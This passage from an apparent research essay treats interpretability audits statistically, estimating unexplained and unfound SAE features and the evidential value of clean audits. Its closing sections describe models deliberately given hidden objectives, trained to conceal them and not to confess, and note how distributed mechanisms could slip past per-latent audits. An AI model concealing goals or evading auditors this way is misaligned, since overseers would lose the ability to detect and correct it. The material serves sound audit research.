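The method assumes that a unit's outcome would be the same in either round, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A survey can violate this assumption if people answer differently in person than by post, or if a larger payment changes their answers.

An audit could easily violate it as well. If the auditors judged the first 60,000 latents by their descriptions and the 300 by switching them off and measuring the effect, the higher hazard rate among the 300 might come from the better test, which might also find more hazards among the 60,000. Good scores can be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Auditors can check for this by putting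 a random sample of the explained latents through the intensive procedure too.

Repeated attempts can also produce false successes. If a meaningless latent has a 5% chance of passing the explanation test by luck, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Auditors should therefore score the final description on passages they did not use in any earlier attempt.

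### Have harder looks changed verdicts before?

A follow-up is only worth doing if greater effort often turns failures into successes. Research on neurons suggests that it can. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata recalls that 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the most generous measure. He also recalls that in the same year Bricken and colleagues gave neurons in a one-layer model scores out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

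Cammarata's October 2026 estimate for Qwen3-32B is far more favourable. By that estimate, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Tigges and colleagues' tests of neuron descriptions and Shone and Dunlap's sampled estimate also suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had believed.

These numbers don't measure what happens when someone returns to the same unexplained features, because the models, tools and thresholds all changed between 2023 and 2026. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the networks. Cammarata retrained an old image-recognition network, InceptionV1, with modern architectural changes but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the retrained version. OpenAI also raised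 its scores by changing the activation function of the model it was explaining.

Cammarata says that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. When Cammarata counted only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that these samples were relatively small.

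Cases in which researchers re-examined the same neuron are better evidence about whether more effort helps. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of the odd cases, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. OpenAI improved the scores of its existing explanations by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the explanations. Both cases give reason to expect that a follow-up would explain some of the features that had resisted explanation, but neither shows how many.

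According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda finds it interesting but not a significant update. The article also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because they are measuring shares of different things. An auditor could describe nearly every neuron well and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

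Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, so tracing a computation through neurons need not involve more units. But Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored significantly worse than SAE latents on automatic interpretability, even counting only the most active neurons on each token.

Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, the remainder is large. Qwen3-32B's published configuration has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, so it has

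64 × 25,600 × 2 = 3,276,800 poles.

The 2% to 4% of poles that resisted explanation amount to about 66,000 to 131,000. That is a lot to study intensively, but an auditor could draw 400 of them at random. If more effort explained three quarters of the 400, the share of all poles the auditor had to treat as unknown would fall to between 0.5% and 1%.

### Latents that make sense only by their effects

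Changing the method can help much more than putting more resources into the same one, which may achieve little. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored not much higher than those by the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and that showing the explainer more examples helped only slightly.

Auditors who return to unexplained features can test them on different text. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the open model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the sparse autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active. Auditors who had judged the inactive latents impossible to explain would have been wrong about most of them.

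An auditor can also describe what a latent does to the model's output instead of what activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to write words associated with reputation. Its inputs have no simple description, because it is active wherever such words are likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of passage. A description of its inputs, the usual kind, scored only 0.6 on a test where guessing would give about 0.5. An auditor who relied on that test might well have counted the latent as unexplained.

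Paulo and colleagues call such latents output features, and they score descriptions of them by experiment. They let the model write some text normally and some while they intervene on the latent. A second model then reads the text, and the score measures how much more likely it finds the proposed description after reading the altered text:

score = average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text)].

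The comparison has to use interventions of equal strength. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself, which is easy to describe but not informative.

In the late layer that Paulo and colleagues tested, latents with low scores for explanations of their inputs were on average slightly easier to explain by their effects. So a follow-up that tests effects should explain some latents that repeated attempts to describe their inputs never would. The method may work less well earlier in a model, because a latent's effect on the output is fairly direct in a late layer.

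A latent's effects are also closer to what an auditor needs to know, because its hazard depends on what it causes. An auditor who finds that a latent makes the model write malicious code has learned something important even without knowing what activates it. But the auditor still can't say how often the latent will be active in use, and a strong intervention might produce effects that never occur naturally.

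### Why a trend across rounds can mislead

If the auditors make several rounds of attempts, they can compare the hazard rates in successive rounds. The trend may not hold for the remaining latents, because easy latents tend to be explained first and those left are harder than most of the ones the auditors explained.

Suppose that 10,000 failures consist of 8,000 moderately difficult latents, none of them hazardous, and 2,000 very difficult ones, of which 5% are hazardous. Each round explains half of the remaining moderate latents but only a tenth of the remaining difficult ones. On average, the results would be:

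| Round | Explained | Hazardous | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 10 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 2,180 | 9 | 0.41% |
| 3 | 1,162 | 8 | 0.70% |
| Never explained | 2,458 | 73 | 3.0% |

The auditors see only the first three rows. The rate rises by a factor of about 1.7 from each row to the next, so they might predict a rate of 1.2% among the remaining latents. The true rate is 3.0%, and nearly three quarters of the hazards are among the latents they never explained. The auditors would be right that harder latents are more often hazardous, but they would greatly underestimate the rate.

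It could also overstate it. The remaining latents might be accidents of the SAE's training that correspond to nothing the model uses. No amount of effort would explain them, so their hazard rate would be zero. The first three rows could be identical in that case.

Success rates also tend to fall as the easy latents run out, in this example from 42% to 38% to 32%. Auditors who explained three quarters of the failures in one follow-up therefore shouldn't expect to explain as large a share of the rest in the next.

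Coppock and colleagues suggest a compromise between trusting the resolved cases and assuming the worst. The researcher assumes that some fraction of the people who did not respond even to the follow-up have the most extreme possible outcome, and that the rest resemble those who responded to it. The researcher then raises the fraction until the conclusion changes. In their own experiment, a result that was significant at the 10% level lost its significance when the fraction reached only 7%.

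In the invented audit, assuming that none of the 100 unexplained latents in the follow-up is hazardous gives a hazardous share of 0.145%, or about 1,450 latents in the dictionary. Assuming that one of them (1%) is hazardous adds about 1,000 to the total.

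## Can the features that no tool has yet found be counted?

A follow-up can only examine latents that are already in the dictionary. Features without a latent aren't on any list, so auditors can't sample them or study them more closely. Ecologists have no list of the fish in a lake either, so they estimate how many they have missed from how often they catch the same fish again.

### Catching twice

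The simplest method, capture-recapture, needs two catches. A biologist nets 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist nets another 100 and finds that 20 have marks. If the second net took marked and unmarked fish at the same rate, the first catch was about 20% of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 500. In general,

population ≈ first catch × second catch ÷ number in both.

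Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points are like two catches of fish, and the latents they share are like the marked fish that turn up in the second catch. The counts below come from applying this method to published figures that researchers collected for other purposes.

### Nine dictionaries for one layer

The most useful figures come from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026). They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The SAEs all saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

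Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE does not correspond to latent 5 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the decoder vectors, which determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction, and for the encoder vectors, which determine when it is active. They counted a pair as a shared feature only if both pairings included it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

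By this test, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, the overlap was only 30%. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero.

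The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and the least active ones in only one. But many latents without a counterpart were active more often than latents found in all nine, so frequency is a poor guide to whether a latent will appear in other SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, given one stable and one unstable latent, a predictor that uses only frequency ranks them correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that uses six statistics from a single training run is correct 87% of the time.

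Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one also had good explanations. One latent, which responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had an explanation that scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Any single SAE therefore lacks some features that people could understand.

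Sharing also depends on the training settings. Larger dictionaries and those with more latents active at once shared less, while longer training increased sharing. SAEs trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number k of latents active on each token. In *Neighbor Crowding*, about 64% of latents were stable when k was 64, but almost none when k was 256.

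### Why two catches give too low a count

For Pythia's sixth layer, the capture-recapture formula gives

32,768 × 32,768 ÷ (0.42 × 32,768) = 32,768 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 78,000 features.

This assumes that an SAE is equally likely to find every feature. If that were so, a latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from any other SAE, and a 1.3% chance (0.58⁸) of being absent from all eight. In fact, 35% of latents were absent from all eight, so SAEs must find some features nearly every time and others hardly ever.

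The estimate is too low when some features are more likely to be found than others. Suppose a layer has 10,000 common features that every SAE finds and 100,000 rare ones that each SAE finds 10% of the time. Each SAE has 20,000 latents, and two SAEs share 11,000 of them (10,000 common and 1,000 rare), which is 55% of each SAE's latents. The formula gives about 36,000 features, about a third of the true 110,000.

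The nine Pythia SAEs show the same problem. Each has about 11,500 latents with no counterpart in any of the others, which makes about 103,000 in all. If each of these is a separate feature, they alone outnumber the 78,000 features that the layer supposedly contains.

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound that allows for unequal chances. Write f₁ for the number of features found in exactly one catch and f₂ for the number found in exactly two. With n catches,

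features never found ≥ (n − 1)/n × f₁² ÷ (2f₂).

The bound uses features found once or twice because they are the hardest to catch and so the most like those never found. A feature that each catch finds with probability p contributes (1 − p)ⁿ to the expected number never found, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected number found once (f₁), and ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² to the expected number found twice (f₂). Ignoring constants, the second term is the geometric mean of the other two. Summing over all features and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound. It is exact when every feature has the same p. If p varies, the expected number never found is higher than the bound.

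Paulo and Belrose don't report f₂, but their figures limit how large it could be. If each pair of SAEs shares 42% of its latents, an average latent has 3.36 counterparts in the other eight SAEs. Since 35% of latents have none, at most 26% can have exactly one, and only if all the remaining latents have eight. That makes f₂ at most about 39,000. With f₁ at 103,000, at least 122,000 features remain unfound. At the maximum f₂, the nine SAEs would have found about 155,000 distinct features, so the layer would have at least 277,000. This reconstruction is rough, because it assumes that the 42% holds for every pair and that matches are consistent from one SAE to the next, but its total is more than three times the two-catch estimate.

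### What a tenth dictionary would add

Predicting whether the next specimen will belong to a new species is easier than estimating the total number of species. The classic method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If f₁ species appeared exactly once among n specimens, the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species is about f₁/n.

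One specimen belongs to one species, but one SAE contains thousands of features. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, studied this second kind of data, in which each observation shows several features at once. The formula stays the same but now estimates a number of new features, which can be far greater than 1:

expected new features in the next observation ≈ f₁/n.

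To see why, take a feature that each observation shows with probability p. The chance that it is absent from the first n observations and present in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 observations is n + 1 times as large, because any of them could be the one that shows it. So the expected number of new features in the next observation is the expected number that appear exactly once in n + 1 observations, divided by n + 1. When n is large, using n instead of n + 1 makes little difference.

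For the Pythia SAEs, f₁/n is 103,000 ÷ 9, or about 11,500. A tenth SAE would therefore add about 11,500 latents that none of the first nine contained, or slightly fewer because the share of new latents is still falling. If that share levels off above zero, every further SAE will add thousands more. Geometry limits the total in principle, but this layer's 768 dimensions can hold more than 10¹⁰⁰ directions with every pair below a similarity of 0.7.

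Ayed and colleagues also give confidence intervals, but these assume that features appear independently of one another within an observation. SAEs violate this assumption because a latent used for one feature is not available for another. Eriksson's *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) drops it and treats only whole observations as independent, like packs of trading cards. Its guarantees need an upper limit on the size of an observation, and nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each are probably too few and too large for the guarantees to be of much use.

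Eriksson also describes a case that no estimator can handle, in which all the animals live in one cave and an expedition finds either all of them or none. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs had the same design and the same training text. None of them could find a feature that only other text would reveal, or one that SAEs of this type can't represent and that is therefore left in the reconstruction error. Training more SAEs this way would not add such features to the count.

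### When two latents count as one feature

Failed matches have the opposite bias and make the estimate too high. In fieldwork, this happens when a mark falls off and a recaptured fish looks new. If two Pythia SAEs really shared 60% of their latents but the test matched only 42%, the two-catch estimate should be 55,000 instead of 78,000. Chao's bound is even more sensitive to failed matches because it squares f₁.

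In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence that many apparently new latents are not new. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared, using a looser test that compares only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

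That last group has about 1,600 latents per run. If a run finds at most one in 20 of such features, there would be at least 32,000 of them, twice the size of the dictionary. But the unstable latents lie in a region of activation space with 20 to 27% fewer effective dimensions than the region the stable ones occupy, and this region was nearly the same in every run. The SAEs seem to describe the same region with different sets of latents.

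Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If each run used 20 latents for the plane, capture-recapture would give an estimate of 80 features there instead of 20. The researchers stress that this is one way unstable latents can arise, and that they have not shown it explains all of them.

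Two latents can be the same feature in several senses. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their decoder directions, by when they are active, and by their effects on the model's output. They prove that two latents can have exactly the same decoder direction but never be active on the same input, or have decoder directions at right angles but always be active together.

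Suppose one SAE has a single latent for dogs, and another has three latents with the same direction, one each for English, French and German text. If the three languages contribute equally, the activity of each language-specific latent has a similarity of √(1/3), or about 0.58, to that of the general one. An auditor who compares directions will find that all three match if several latents can match the same one, but will find one match and two new features if pairs must be one-to-one. An auditor who compares activity, with a threshold of 0.7, will find no matches.

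Suvorikova and colleagues therefore measure correspondence by degree. They weight each latent by its average squared activation and calculate how best to distribute the weight of one dictionary's latents over the other's. In a very small language model, two latents from different SAEs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight. So the second latent does almost everything the first does, and more. Capture-recapture can't represent this kind of partial overlap, because it counts each fish as either marked or unmarked.

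An auditor looking for hazards should care most about how features affect the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched latents changes the output in the same way, using the image model DINOv2. More matched pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6. The paper recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have similar directions.

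### Is there a definite number to find?

All these estimates depend on the assumption that a model has a definite number of features, which there are good reasons to doubt. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents would be enough. But an SAE with room for nine could have one for each combination, such as "red circle", and would then need only one active latent per object instead of two. Similarly, there may be no fact about the model that determines whether "dog" is a single feature or a separate feature for each breed.

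Paulo and Belrose note that researchers have broken down latents by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein can decompose into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A model might also encode knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program could always move its knights legally because of how its parts work together, without any direction that represents the rule.

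Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up activation space but does not list everything the model uses. They also observe that dictionaries seem to diverge as they get larger. On this view, the 277,000 figure describes how many different latents a training procedure tends to produce, and Pythia itself only indirectly.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should make consistency a goal, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. But this score is the average similarity of paired latents, so it isn't comparable with the 42%. If 60% of pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also draw on a theorem under which any two dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly, with at most k active entries per input, must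 be the same. The theorem requires a particular set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of entries and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. That is 940,800 examples for their own toy problem, which has 16 features with 3 active at a time, and more than anyone could collect for a real dictionary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make the strongest case for a definite number. Their theory of atomic features implies that SAEs find features in order of prevalence. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M. They prove that no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K entries, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K entries on some input. For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save space with the word "sidewalktree", but they would need a second word meaning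 "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own.

The theorem doesn't rule out the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes, because it assumes that every combination of K features occurs, including red with blue, and that their strengths vary separately. If a model's colours and shapes always appear at fixed strengths, one latent per combination works. How closely real activations meet the theorem's assumptions is an empirical question.

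Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested embedding models and found that about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, few latents were stable, although explanations of the latents could still score well. Stable latents therefore seem to reflect something the model has learned.

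This is good evidence that common features are more than accidents of one training run. The evidence is much weaker for rare features, which were less likely to persist in the embedding models too. Most unfound features are rare, so a count of them depends on the part of the dictionary where the theory has least support. The theory also doesn't give the total number of features, M, which its proponents say is unknown and probably very large.

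### Bounding how often something new appears

Auditors who can't count the unfound features can still estimate how often the model's users will run into one. Suppose they draw 10,000 sessions at random from real use and sort the failures into types, 50 of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then that the next session has about a 0.5% chance of showing a new type of failure. That chance could come from 50 unseen types that each occur in one in 10,000 sessions, or from 5 million that each occur in one in a billion, and the estimate is useful because auditors don't need to know which.

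Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound on this chance that, like Asiaee's intervals, remains valid whenever the developer stops testing. It works like a gambler who bets that new failures are rarer than some rate u. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − N),

where N is 1 if the session brought a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is at least u, the game is fair or worse, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. Once that happens, the developer can reject u with 95% confidence. New failures are common at first and would ruin an early gambler, so the method divides the stake among bets that start at different times.

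Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had helped sort the failures into 538 types. Certifying that the chance of a new type was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A variant that relied mostly on automated labels needed only 896 careful labels but 8,943 sessions. A 10% chance is far too high for a dangerous failure, and a stricter limit would need more testing. The sessions must also resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Attackers who search for unusual inputs would break that condition.

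An auditor could apply the same bound to a model's internals by tracing each session and counting it as new if its main mechanism is unlike any seen before. The result would depend on how finely the auditor distinguishes mechanisms. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar dependence in one set of movement-sensor recordings. It defines the blind spot as the total probability of all situations that a dataset contains fewer than τ times. Dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 situations and a larger blind spot. With still finer categories and τ set to 5, the blind spot reached about 95%. These results use observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate, so a situation that never appeared in the data counts as having zero probability.

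Pal and colleagues also propose a version that weights each situation by its risk:

weighted blind spot = sum of (probability × risk) over rarely observed situations.

The expected harm from unseen failures is closer to what an auditor wants to know than their total probability, but nobody knows how harmful an unseen failure would be. The expected harm is therefore limited only by the total probability multiplied by the worst possible harm. If the probability is 0.1% per session and the worst possible harm is 10 on some scale, the expected harm is at most 0.01 per session. If the worst possible harm is a million, the limit is 1,000.

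More testing may hardly reduce the harm, because it finds the common failures first. Imagine 100 harmless types of failure that each occur in one session in 100,000, and one disastrous type that occurs in one in 10 million. Before testing, the chance that a session shows an unseen failure is about 0.1%. After a million test sessions, the developer will probably have seen every harmless type, and the expected chance of an unseen failure will have fallen more than 7,000-fold. But there is still a 90% chance that the disastrous type has not appeared, in which case users will encounter it as often as before.

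## How much does a clean result say when the danger may lie in one rare feature?

If an audit of a large random sample of features finds no hazardous ones, that is good evidence that hazardous features are uncommon, but much weaker evidence that there are none.

### What a random sample can rule out

In another variant of the invented audit, the auditors draw 60,000 latents at random from the dictionary of 1,000,000, explain every one and find no hazards. If a share p of the latents is hazardous, the chance that n random draws are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

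(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 60,000 latents, it gives an upper limit of 0.005%, or about 50 hazardous latents in the dictionary. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 48, because the auditors never draw the same latent twice. A company could rely on this result if it tolerates up to 1,000 hazardous latents, but not if it can't tolerate any.

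The same reasoning gives the chance of missing every hazard. If K of the N latents are hazardous, a random sample of n misses all of them with probability

C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K,

because each hazardous latent has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, and for small K these chances are almost independent.

| Hazardous latents in the dictionary | Chance that a 6% sample misses them all | Share to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
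|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 54% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Choosing latents more cleverly would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, studied filters such as the searches lawyers use to select documents for review. Suppose a filter excludes N₀ items, and an auditor wants to show that fewer than m of them are relevant. They proved that any valid audit that usually succeeds when none of the excluded items are relevant must check on the order of N₀/m of them. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose each item and also checks everything the filter selected. Showing that the filter missed nothing requires m = 1, so the auditor must check a large share of the excluded items.

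### Hazards spread over many units

These calculations assume that an auditor who examines a hazardous latent will recognise it, which may not be true if the harmful mechanism is spread over many units that each look harmless. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks distribute a concept across several units to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism was still readable even though it was distributed.

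That is encouraging, but a harmful mechanism could be made of ordinary concepts. A mechanism for misleading inspectors might combine latents for inspections, rounding numbers and a reassuring tone, all of which have innocent uses. Testing one latent at a time could also miss such a mechanism, just as it can miss one with a backup. If 20 latents each add 1 to a score, and the model misbehaves whenever the score is above 15, the auditor would have to switch off five at once to stop the behaviour.

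An audit also covers a much smaller share of combinations than of individual latents. If auditors examine a random share r of the latents, they examine both members of only about r² of the pairs. At 6% coverage that is 0.36%, or about 1.8 billion of the dictionary's 500 billion pairs. Testing the two latents together would take one more experiment for each of those pairs.

A sample is more likely to include part of a mechanism when the mechanism is spread across more latents. A 6% sample has a 71% chance of including at least one of the 20 latents. But if an auditor needs to see two of them before becoming suspicious, the chance falls to 34%.

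### What a clean search is worth

A random sample would have to include nearly the whole dictionary to have a good chance of finding a single hazardous latent. Auditors therefore search instead, starting with features chosen for relevance and following up whatever looks odd. A good search could quickly find something that a 6% sample would almost certainly miss. But nobody knows the chance that the search would have reached any particular latent, so the formulas above no longer apply. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that checks on the items a filter selected cannot put a useful limit on what the filter missed.

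The value of a clean search instead depends on its detection probability, d, which is the chance that it would find a hazardous mechanism if the model had one. Let h be the probability, before the audit, that the model has such a mechanism, and let f be the chance that the search raises a false alarm about a harmless model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hazard after a clean result is

h(1 − d) ÷ [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

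Suppose that 10% of models have a hazard (h), the search detects 75% of those hazards (d), and there are no false alarms. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hazard and the search misses 25 of them. The 900 harmless models also get a clean result, so a model with a clean result has a 25/925, or 2.7%, chance of being hazardous. If d is only 20%, the search misses 80 of the 100, and the chance is 80/980, or 8.2%. In either case, the auditor could truthfully report that an extensive search found nothing.

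A random 6% sample has a d of 6% for a single hazardous latent, so a clean result would lower the chance of a hazard only from 10% to 9.5%. Lowering it from 10% to 0.1% would take a d of about 99.1%. False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the search with a d of 75% wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, a clean result would leave a 3.4% chance of a hazard instead of 2.7%. If it flagged harmless models as often as hazardous ones, a clean result would leave the chance at 10%.

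People will disagree about h, but they can still agree on how much a clean result should change the odds of a hazard. It multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), whatever they were before. If d is 75% and there are no false alarms, it divides them by four. A regulator who started at 50% would end at 20%, and a developer who started at 1% would end at 0.25%.

A second search with the same d would divide the odds by four again if it missed flaws independently of the first. If both searches miss the same flaws, the second doesn't change the odds.

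### Auditing games

To measure d, researchers need models that they know contain a hazard. They usually plant one and see whether auditors can find it. The best-known such test is the auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 and described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

They planted the objective in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some preferences were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

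Anthropic had four teams investigate the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their techniques included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. Their success rate was 75%, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If the true rate were 19%, a clean result would reduce a 10% chance of a hazard only to about 8.2%. All four teams also studied the same model, so their success rate may not apply to other flaws.

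### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same planted model to AI agents. They wanted to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tool they had used on Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average of

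‖h − ĥ‖²,

so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before this training, the NLAs explained about 30 to 40% of the activations' variance, and afterwards 60 to 80%.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The two copies first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be processing, which gives the descriptions their readable style. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, tested the effect of bad guesses by starting an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B from implausible statements. That NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods.

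In the auditing game, the agents could talk to the planted model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found explanations that described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

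The NLA therefore raised the success rate at least fourfold, but the agents still failed in more than five runs out of six. Even if the chance of detecting a hazard were 15%, a clean result would lower a 10% chance that one exists only to 8.6%. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd behaviour to its cause and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. Both tools were trained on general text without the invented documents.

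Agents sometimes did worse with more access. Those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could also search the data from later training. Agents with the later data tended to assume that it was the source of the problem, so they searched in the wrong place.

The NLA results also depended on where the auditors looked. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested, they used NLAs to describe 50 random tokens from each response. In one scenario, this detected less awareness than the model had stated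 in its written reasoning, apparently because those statements took up only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long.

The formula for the probability of missing every hazard also applies to sampling tokens. If 20 tokens in a response of 5,000 were informative, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them 82% of the time. But even tokens next to the written statements didn't reveal the awareness, so describing more tokens might not have revealed it either.

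### What access to internals added in AuditBench

Testing one model with one planted flaw can't show how detection varies between flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

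An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's 10 final guesses matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the investigated model then continued as plain text.

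Tools that read or changed the internals helped only on some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these five tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The best outside tool reached 86.6% on those models. On models trained on demonstrations, access to internals made almost no difference, and the success rate was about 34% with or without it. One tool, which pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

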